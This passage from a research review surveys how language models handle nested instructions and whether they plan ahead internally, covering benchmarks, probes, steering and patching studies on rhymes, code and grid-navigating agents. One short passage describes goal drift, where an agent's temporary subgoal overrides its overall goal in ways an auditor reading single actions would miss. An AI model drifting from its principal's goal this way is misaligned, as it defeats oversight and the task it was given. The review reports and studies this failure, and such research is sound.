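| Selection, depth 1 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| Selection, depth 2 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
| Selection, depth 3 or more | 69.4 | 67.5 | 47.5 |
| Selection and Chain together | 67.5 | 57.1 | 50.5 |

Scores fall with depth, but there are only 46 Selection instructions at the deepest level, and they are also almost twice as long as the shallowest ones and have twice as many questions.

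The scoring rule also lowers the scores for Chain and Selection. Suppose a Chain has two tasks with two questions each, and a model has an independent 88.1% chance of satisfying each question, GPT-4's rate on And instructions. The first task would score 88.1%. A question about the second task counts only if the answers to it and to both questions about the first task are "yes", so the second task would score 0.881³, or 68.4%. The average is 78.2%, close to GPT-4's actual score of 78.7% on Chains without nesting. Real Chains vary in shape, so the close match is partly luck, but the rule alone could produce a drop of this size.

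Later models have similar overall scores. *LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for GPT-4o, 73.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 78.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o's score is lower than the 80.0% that Wen and colleagues reported for the older GPT-4, so the two studies probably scored responses differently.

### Many constraints at once

If a model meets each of ten independent constraints 95% of the time, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 20 such constraints, it meets them all about 36% of the time. Success falls here without any nesting, so a drop in success on longer instructions is not evidence that a model fails to represent their structure.

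Treating the failures as independent is an assumption. If they all fell on the same responses, the model would meet all ten constraints 95% of the time, and if no two fell on the same response, it would do so only 50% of the time.

On recent benchmarks, models score much lower when they must meet every constraint in an instruction than when each constraint is scored separately. In Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o met 58.5% of the individual constraints in AgentIF, a benchmark of instructions for agents. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that even the best model met every constraint in fewer than 30% of AgentIF's instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) reports that this rate was close to zero for every model when instructions were longer than 6,000 words. On the coding tasks of *SWE-IF* (2025), most of the advanced models met all the constraints less than half the time once there were three or more.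 Much of this decline follows from multiplying the success rates for individual constraints, since even the best model met a single constraint less than 90% of the time.

A better test is to measure how often a model follows each instruction alone, as *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) did for GPT-4o, and multiply the rates. If the model follows all the instructions together much less often than the product, the instructions may be interfering with one another. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that growing tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as more are added.

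Instructions can interfere with each other even when they are not nested. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave 20 models a flat list of 10 to 500 rules, each requiring a keyword. The strongest models' performance was stable at first, then declined sharply past a certain number of rules. A fixed success rate per rule would not produce this sudden drop, so each rule must have become harder to follow as others were added. To isolate the effect of nesting, researchers would have to compare nested instructions with flat ones that have the same length and the same number of active constraints.

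### Conditions inside conditions

One test by Wen and colleagues comes closer to measuring structure. They grouped instructions that had the same branches but different facts, so that each required a different branch. For example, the "Mona Lisa" instruction is grouped with one about a painting of a galloping horse, which requires English. A model passes a group only if it gets everything right in every version, so it can't pass by always picking the same branch. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups with nested Selections.

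The test rules out one shortcut, but a low score could still come from ordinary mistakes within the right branch, because the success rates for individual questions multiply here too. If a group had three versions with four questions each, a model that satisfied each question independently 85% of the time would pass only 14% of the groups.

*Video-IFBench* (2026) covers newer models and deeper trees, in tasks about the content of videos. Gemini-3-Pro passed 64.6% of tasks with trees 2 to 4 levels deep and 55.6% of tasks with trees 8 to 14 levels deep. Qwen3.5-397B's pass rate fell from 40.5% to 22.2%. If each level independently added the same risk of failure, a pass rate of 64.6% at depth 3 would imply about 20% at depth 11. Gemini-3-Pro did much better than that, so many of its failures may have had causes that don't grow with depth, such as misjudging the video. The branch it had to follow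 may also have often been much shorter than the deepest one.

The same benchmark provides stronger evidence of a shortcut. When researchers moved the correct branch to different positions within the same set of branches, performance clearly changed. A model that evaluated each condition properly should not be sensitive to their order. Wen and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2024. Their annotators had put the correct branch first in about 70% of two-branch instructions, so the team rewrote the conditions to balance the positions.

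Scoring can also hide errors of scope. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, excludes conditional requirements from scoring when their conditions never arise. This is reasonable for measuring compliance. However, a model that asks for approval when the report names no client has attached the request to the wrong place in the tree, and it would lose no marks unless a separate item forbade unnecessary requests.

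### Four causes of failure

That unnecessary request for approval could have at least four causes:

- **The model never parsed the structure.** It treated the request as separate from "if it names a client".
- **It parsed the structure but lost it.** It had the right scope after reading the instruction but no longer had it after writing the summary.
- **It held the structure, but something else outvoted it.** A general habit of checking with people, or another instruction, pushed harder in the other direction.
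- **The task was too hard.** It understood the instruction but mistook a supplier named in the report for a client.

All four produce the same response, so researchers would need to look at activations at different times and change one thing at a time.

| Cause | Scope decodable at the end of the instruction? | Scope decodable just before the mistake? | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
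| Never parsed | No | No | State what to do in each case separately |
| Parsed but lost | Yes | No | Repeat the instruction before the action |
| Held but outvoted | Yes | Yes | Remove the competing influence or strengthen the scope signal |
| Task too hard | Yes | Yes | Tell the model that the report names no client |

Probe results need the usual checks, along with patching to confirm that the model uses the information the probes find. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, partly because a model might look up the condition only when it reaches the action.

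The closing-bracket errors that Rai and colleagues studied are the clearest example of correct information being overridden within a model, since strengthening the reliable attention heads corrected nearly all of them. Nobody appears to have shown the same for a nested instruction. Wen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in Selection, where they think the main difficulty includes carrying out the right branch without interference from the others.

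Researchers have better tools for identifying tasks that are too hard. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives models the same questions with a standard instruction and with one that requires a different answer. It counts only the questions that the model got right under the standard instruction and measures how often the model still gives the standard answer when told not to. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and repeats 20 of those 80 answers under the other instruction, its failure rate is 25%. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) separates competence from instruction following by checking whether an answer is of the requested type, even if it is wrong. For the office instruction, the equivalent would be to check separately whether the report names a client.

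### Probes for progress and compliance

PRISM showed that many instructions are recoverable while a model writes its response, but its lists don't show an instruction's scope or whether the model has complied with it yet. In an earlier study, *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) looked for a record of progress. They asked four models to write sentences containing up to five keywords, and used a linear probe on the last layer to predict, at each token of the response, how many keywords the model had used so far. The correlation with the true count was between 0.85 and 0.90.

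Chen and Wan concluded that models may keep track of which constraints they have completed. But the number of completed constraints can only rise as the sentence goes on, and the study reports no baseline that uses position alone. In the study's example, "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head", with the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", token position correlates at 0.97 with the number of keywords used. Position would predict less well across sentences of different lengths, but it could explain much of the result. The probe's average error was 0.53 to 0.68 keywords, which is large for a count that never exceeds five. Even a perfect count wouldn't show which keywords were still missing.

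Their intervention is more informative. They found that the models relied much more on the models' own earlier output than on the keywords, so they increased the attention paid to the keywords. The share of sentences containing every keyword rose from 82.2% to 88.9% for LLaMA2-7B and from 80.4% to 89.0% for Mistral-7B. The keywords were already in the prompt, so these failures are consistent with the information being available but having too little influence. However, the keywords formed a flat list, so attending to them more didn't require the model to connect a condition to an action.

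Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a signal in a model's activations of whether it would comply, and found a direction that separated successes from failures. The direction worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, so a probe trained on length limits, for example, might not work for required keywords. Moving activations along this direction improved compliance more than moving them along random directions did. The direction was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction.

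This is causal evidence that something in the activations before the response affects compliance. It isn't evidence that the model represents the instruction's structure, since clearer wording could help a model in any of the four ways. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) also found that internal states improved estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction but remained inadequate in more complex cases.

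### Steering towards constraints

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made a steering vector for each of many constraints by comparing prompts with and without an instruction such as "answer in lowercase". Adding the vector when the prompt lacked the instruction raised compliance with format constraints from about 10% to about 30% across four models. When the prompt included the instruction, steering helped two of the four models.

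Stolfo and colleagues expected the vector for "do not use the word *step*" to discourage the word, but vectors of this kind made the forbidden word more likely. The vectors had captured the word but not the negation applied to it. The researchers solved this by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A vector can therefore influence the output reliably while carrying only the content of an instruction and not the relation between its parts. The model may still represent the negation somewhere else, or in a form that averaging removes.

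Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 towards two constraints at once, such as a format and a length limit, which ComplexBench classes as an And instruction. Compliance with both improved. They added the two vectors at different layers because earlier research had largely failed to merge several vectors into one. A fixed pair of vectors can't express a condition. For example, "use JSON, and stay under 200 words if the report names a client" would need the length vector only for some reports, so something would have to evaluate the condition to determine when to add that vector.

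*SAIF* (2025) steers models using features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It too deals mainly with single tasks such as translation, and the steered models sometimes only partly follow complex instructions.

### Predicting success before the response

If the cause of a failure is already present when the model finishes reading the prompt, a probe might detect it before the model starts to respond. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the final token of the prompt to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow a format, either exactly three bullet points or JSON with certain fields. The probes made a prediction only when they were confident. For JSON, these predictions were right at least 84% of the time. But on two of the three sets of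 questions, the probes were confident for only a small share of the prompts (over 8%), and on the third they never were. Across their experiments, Ashok and May also found that predictions were somewhat less accurate for longer outputs.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used stricter baselines in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, though for mathematics and programming rather than instructions. They compared linear probes with predictors given only the length of the question or the words it contained. The table gives the AUC for predicting success, where random guessing scores 0.5.

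| Model and task | Probe | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics, one attempt | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, one attempt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

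The mathematics results for GPT-OSS use the most common of five answers, and the programming result counts success in any of five attempts.

The probe usually predicts better than the baselines, but the length of the question alone does better in the second row, and the words of the question do better in the last. These baselines would matter even more for nested instructions, where a probe could predict failure just from the number of constraints. The probe's predictions also became less accurate as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, even though the model solved more problems. With longer reasoning, the outcome may depend more on what the model writes after the point where the probe reads its activations.

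A useful experiment would test whether a probe can predict failure on instructions that have the same length and number of constraints but different nesting. If it can, it would give an operator an early warning. The result wouldn't show why the model fails, because the probe could be detecting that the model has misread a condition or simply that the task is hard.

### Written reasoning and training

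A model can also write out the structure before it responds. For example, it might note that a report names no client, so neither later action applies. But merely asking for step-by-step reasoning often makes compliance worse. The UTU Team (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, found that models tended to paraphrase the instruction without working out how its constraints were related. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports similar problems on ComplexBench and on IFEval, a benchmark of simpler constraints.

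Splitting up the instruction doesn't reliably help either. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 carry out each part in a separate turn, its average score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%, and its score on the deepest Selections fell from 47.5% to 41.1%. They suspect that errors accumulated from turn to turn. But the models in *SWE-IF* followed instructions better over several turns than all at once, and Zhang and colleagues saw large gains from splitting up nested tool calls. Splitting reduces how much structure the model has to handle at one time, but it also adds steps where the model can go wrong.

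The UTU Team trained models to reason about complex instructions. A response earned a reward of +2 if it met every active constraint, partial credit if it met some, and −2 if it met none. The team also filtered out responses with shallow reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 11.74% on average across seven benchmarks and performed about as well as one with 8 billion.

Ren and colleagues built the tree into the reward. Constraints that apply together count equally, and only the active branch of a condition counts. In a sequence, each failure reduces the credit for later steps. If the first of three steps fails and the penalty factor is 0.5, the reward is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, where a plain average would give 0.67. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on ComplexBench from 66.1% to 70.0%, and Qwen3-8B's from 78.5% to 79.2%. Another 7B model scored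 3.9 percentage points lower on IFEval when trained on the same data with averaged rewards than when trained with the full method.

After training, words such as "First", "then" and "else" had more influence on the responses in the examples examined. We would expect this if the model had learned to use the structure, but a model can also give more weight to "else" without connecting it to the right condition. The training reward ignores inactive branches, so it may not discourage a model from carrying out both branches when they are compatible.

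Even a large gain from written reasoning wouldn't show what the model represented before it began to write. Once the text states that neither action applies, the model only has to follow an instruction with no nested conditions. The model may not have parsed the nested structure until it wrote out the reasoning, or it may have parsed it already and needed the writing to keep it from being lost or overridden. Each written token also gives the model another pass through its layers, which could let it resolve the conditions one level at a time when it can't resolve them all in a single pass.

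To separate these explanations, researchers could probe and patch the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model writes any reasoning. They could also edit the written reasoning to give "unless" the wrong scope. If the model then acted on the edited scope, its response would depend more on the structure in the written reasoning than on any structure it had formed while reading the instruction.

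## Plans for text not yet written

When a model writes out its reasoning, anyone can read its plan, but a model may also plan part of its response before writing anything. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for such planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier word, and the words before it have to lead up to it.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not start looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

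Suppressing "rabbit" at that point changed the line's ending to "a powerful habit" and removed the comparison. Tracing back from the word "like" showed that the representation of "rabbit" had activated features that usually come before comparisons. The planned word therefore influenced the wording before it as well as the ending.

The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention had no effect at any token other than the line break.

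This is strong causal evidence, but Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where their method worked. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have missed the plan.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit example into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

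- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word or concept fits.

Decoding a future word from the activations meets neither condition, because it doesn't show that the representation causes anything. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict numbers far ahead, even though the model only has to add 2 to the previous number.

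A representation can also meet the first condition without the second. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was.

### Transcoders and feature circuits

Both teams found the planned words with transcoders. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using many more units, of which only a few are active at a time:

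z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, f is a simple nonlinear function, and each entry of z is a feature. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

A feature circuit links the features active on a particular prompt and weights each link by how much one feature directly increases another. In the carrot couplet, features for the sound of "grab it" lead to features for "rabbit" at the line break, and these lead to features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Because a transcoder is an approximation, researchers change the features in the original model to check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

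These circuits take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show what an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why it attended to the first token. This is a serious limitation for studying nesting, because a model may depend on attending to the right bracket or condition.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with plans for the word after the next one. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

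All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Only the 14B model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. In its circuit for this prompt, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and these activated other features that promote "an".

To test whether these planning features affected the choice between "a" and "an", the researchers set them to zero where a model had been right and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. Removing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening random features didn't help. Cases that called for "a" hardly changed, as one would expect if the models write "a" by default.

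A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features directly promote "an" because the two words often occur together. When the researchers froze all the other features, leaving only this direct influence, the effect was much weaker. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb and the researchers also found planning. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out such numbers but didn't use the number to choose the verb before it, and still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

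### Little backward planning in couplets

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuits show that it used a different method from Haiku. The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copied the rhyming sound from there.

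To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features influenced the ending.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the original second line with the one the model wrote while being steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete both, still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the new wording had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the new wording than after the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

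Hanna and Ameisen did find some short-range plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word appeared. When they used such features to steer the models' continuations of simple stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase around the word, such as "in the night".

### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They made a steering vector for each pair of rhymes and added it at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

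Steering at the word "wing" is weak evidence of a plan, because it may have much the same effect as changing that word in the prompt. A model that doesn't plan ahead would also change its rhyme if "wing" were replaced with "night".

Their test of backward planning is more informative. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, steering one model towards words like "light" had changed its second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If the model still fills in "light" or a similar word when it sees only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", those earlier words must have helped prepare for the rhyme. On unsteered lines, all 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and scores on steered lines were about as high.

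The two studies may disagree because their tests differ. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering stay in place, and their influence on the last word could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, but a line can pass their test if only its last few words lead to the rhyme, as "golden" leads to "light". In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in the four couplets examined. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly influenced the output near the end of the second line. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with planning that usually covers a short phrase.

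Ma and Rui tested where models store the rhyme. As described earlier, probes could decode it at the line break in several models that didn't rely on it there. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token with those from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the completion rhymed with the new word when they did this at every layer.

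| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, they also replaced the activations one layer at a time. Up to about layer 30, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line. After that, it depended on the line break, where the effect peaked at 63% at layer 33.

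Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. To show this, Ma and Rui changed the last word's activation, recorded these heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which is 90% of the peak effect. Random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

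Gemma-3-27B therefore resembles Haiku in keeping the rhyme at the line break, while the Qwen and Llama models use the earlier rhyme word itself. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma2 9B at the line break, whereas Ma and Rui found almost no effect there in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The similarity to Haiku is incomplete, since Haiku represented particular words, while the patches in Gemma show only that the line break carries information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured how the line ended but not whether its earlier words led up to that ending.

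### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria. Features that promoted "habit" affected only the final word, so the model seems to have improvised. The method could still have missed a plan spread across features it doesn't capture.

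In programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. For example, when asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, the model began its code with `digits` because it was about to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "sort", it began with `max_num =` instead and wrote a program that failed.

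Another of their examples is less convincing. The model's formula for the nth tetrahedral number contains a 2, and the researchers traced the plan for this 2 to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. If the problem is worded the usual way, "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model hasn't yet read what it has to calculate when it reaches "find". The feature then can't hold a plan for this formula, although suppressing it could still disrupt how the model reads the problem.

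### How far ahead

A model's planning horizon is how far ahead its current activations carry information about its output. This horizon seems short in ordinary text. Ma and Rui's probes for general text did no better at eight tokens ahead than a baseline that used only word frequencies, though the same kind of probe worked well for rhymes at about that distance.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured horizons in small transformers they had trained. They compressed all the activations from the prompt into a single code from a limited set, and did the same with the final activation at each later token. They calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

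For strings from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's activations carried about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. For finding a path through a graph, it stayed high. On short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which would fit a network that works backwards from the goal. The tasks may explain part of the contrast. A grammar allows many continuations, so later tokens depend on earlier ones that the model has not yet generated, while each graph had only two correct paths.

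The grammar came from the same line of research as Allen-Zhu and Li's grammar. Their networks encoded a detailed tree of the tokens they had read, so a network seems able to represent the nested structure of existing text without a long plan for the text to come.

A model can also become more predictable as it writes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that, in a random generation task, information about future tokens dropped sharply with distance but grew as the model wrote more. For a Llama model, the R² for predicting future tokens rose to nearly 0.8. Some of what looks like a plan may therefore be a pattern the model picks up from its own earlier output.

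### Alternatives that the model didn't choose

Because each of their graphs had two correct paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could also look for traces of the one that the model didn't write. They compared it with a decoy path that was wrong and shared no nodes with either correct path:

ratio = information about the unused correct path / information about the decoy

For problems that the model solved, the ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The activations therefore distinguished the unused solution from the decoy, but this doesn't show that the model compared two plans. A network that traces which nodes lead to the goal would encode both correct paths as a by-product.

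Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found that a probe can easily appear to detect a path the model did not choose. In one version of the experiment, the answer could be worked out by elimination from the model's choice. Sion then built pairs of environments in which the model made the same choice and had the same two remaining options, but the option that led onwards differed between the two environments. A decoder using only the choice and the list of options could be right at most half the time.

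The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.18). As Sion notes, this shows only that the probe didn't find a representation of the alternatives in these environments, not that the model had none.

### The coming response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for plans for whole responses. They trained small nonlinear probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story and the answer that a model would give after explaining its reasoning. They also worked on other datasets for the same task.

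These results show only that the attributes are decodable. The attributes can often be guessed from the prompt, since a request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date, and harder mathematics problems usually take more steps. The comparison with random guessing doesn't account for this, so a predictor given the text of the prompt would be a better baseline. Even a perfect prediction of the number of steps wouldn't show how the steps depend on one another.

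In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the paragraph break. In one method, they copied those activations into an almost empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the paragraph, which a separate decoder turned back into text. They then scored how similar the recovered text was to the real paragraph, with identical texts scoring 1.

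| What the text was based on | Similarity |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an almost empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations therefore contained about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. That was often enough to identify the subject but rarely the details. In one example, the original paragraph advised readers to identify their migraine triggers. The linear method produced general advice about managing migraines, while the copying method produced advice about sleep.

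In a separate experiment, Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on chosen topics. Text recovered from tokens just before the break between paragraphs had little similarity to the second paragraph (0.12), while text recovered at the break had more (0.48). The researchers conclude that the model mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph. The method may understate earlier planning, because a model given an activation from the middle of a paragraph will tend to finish that paragraph, even if the activation also contains a plan for the next one.

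### One goal or a tree of goals

None of the plans described so far clearly has parts inside parts. "Rabbit" is a single goal that influences the words before it by activating features for comparisons, which promote "like". One could call this a goal with a subgoal, but each step has only one step below it, and the evidence doesn't show that the model stores the comparison as a unit with its own parts. A nested plan would need at least two subgoals, and the model would have to keep the second available while carrying out the first.

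The mechanisms found so far also seem to be specific to each task. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases. If models had a general method for placing one plan inside another, it would probably appear in more than one task.

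*Parascopes* seems to contain the only published test of a plan with more than one level. After Llama-3.2-3B had written each text, another model summarised it as an outline of up to five points, each with up to two subpoints. Pochinkov and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict a numerical summary of this outline from Llama's activations at the end of the prompt, and decoded the prediction into text.

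The recovered outlines were at least moderately close to the originals in subject 54% of the time, but only 24% shared even minimal details with them. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs". Another, about student debt, degenerated into repetitions of "Increased Expenditure". The matches in subject aren't strong evidence of a plan, because the prompts specified a title and a list of topics.

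The recovered outlines have points and subpoints, but every outline used in training did too, so the format isn't evidence about the model's plan. The scoring rubric included a category for hierarchy, but the main results cover only subject, details, order and coverage. The researchers conclude that a model this small either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't represent such plans linearly.

A better test would use outlines with the same content but different trees. Suppose a prompt asks for four paragraphs on the costs and risks of two offices, grouped either by office or by topic:

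| Paragraph | Grouped by office | Grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | London: costs | Costs: London |
| 2 | London: risks | Costs: Paris |
| 3 | Paris: costs | Risks: London |
| 4 | Paris: risks | Risks: Paris |

A probe at the end of the prompt might predict the order of the paragraphs even if the model holds only a flat list of them. To test for a tree, researchers could look for the representation of the first main section and replace it with that of another main section. If the model holds a tree, replacing "London" with "Berlin" should change the first two paragraphs together when the report is grouped by office, as should replacing "costs" with "staffing" when it is grouped by topic. With a flat list, researchers would have to change each paragraph's entry separately.

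Larger models would be the best candidates for such a test. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, both kinds of planning improved with model size, and forward planning improved first. The open models in these studies have at most 72 billion parameters, and Haiku dates from 2024, so current leading models may make longer or more structured plans than any found so far.

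## Agents' plans across many actions

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website or a codebase, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Its tasks often have several stages, so a nested plan would help it more than it would help a model writing a couplet.

### Goals, subgoals and actions

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a plan as a list of subgoals, each of which the agent turns into a sequence of low-level actions such as clicks. Adding the overall goal at the root makes this a tree. For a household agent told to heat the mug, then put it on the table, the tree is:

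- goal: a hot mug on the table
  - subgoal: heat the mug
    - actions: go to the counter, pick up the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug
  - subgoal: put the mug on the table
    - actions: go to the table, put down the mug

An agent could produce these six actions in order without representing either subgoal. If it holds the levels separately, "heat the mug" should stay active through the first four actions while the next action keeps changing. The same representation should appear in a kitchen with a different layout, where the actions differ. "Put the mug on the table" should also be recoverable while the agent is still heating the mug. The best test would replace one part of the plan inside the model and leave the text alone:

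| Part replaced | What happens to the mug | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| None | Heated in the microwave | Table |
| "Heat" becomes "cool" | Cooled in the fridge | Table |
| "Table" becomes "shelf" | Heated in the microwave | Shelf |
| Next action only | Heated after one wrong step | Table |

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal dominates an agent's overall goal. For example, an agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needs. Each search looks reasonable by itself, so an auditor who could read only the next action would probably miss the problem.

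### Finding a way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids 7 to 15 cells wide. Each prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model wrote out reasoning before choosing to move up, down, left or right. After each move, it received the updated grid in a new prompt. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

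The researchers recorded activations just before the written reasoning and just after it. They trained probes on these activations to predict whether a given cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small nonlinear probe reached 75.7% accuracy on grids 11 cells wide, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Its accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Other probes estimated the distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps.

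On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that an inaccurate picture of the grid caused some errors, but a random map would also make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training small transformers to predict the next ten moves from the activations. These transformers predicted all ten moves at once, so they could not use earlier predictions to work out later ones. A prediction counted as correct at length N only if the first N moves were all right. Random guessing would succeed with probability 0.25^N, which is 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

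The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. The later activations also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, the earlier activations did better, with 7.3% of five-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences predicted correctly. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations away from the broader route and towards the immediate choice.

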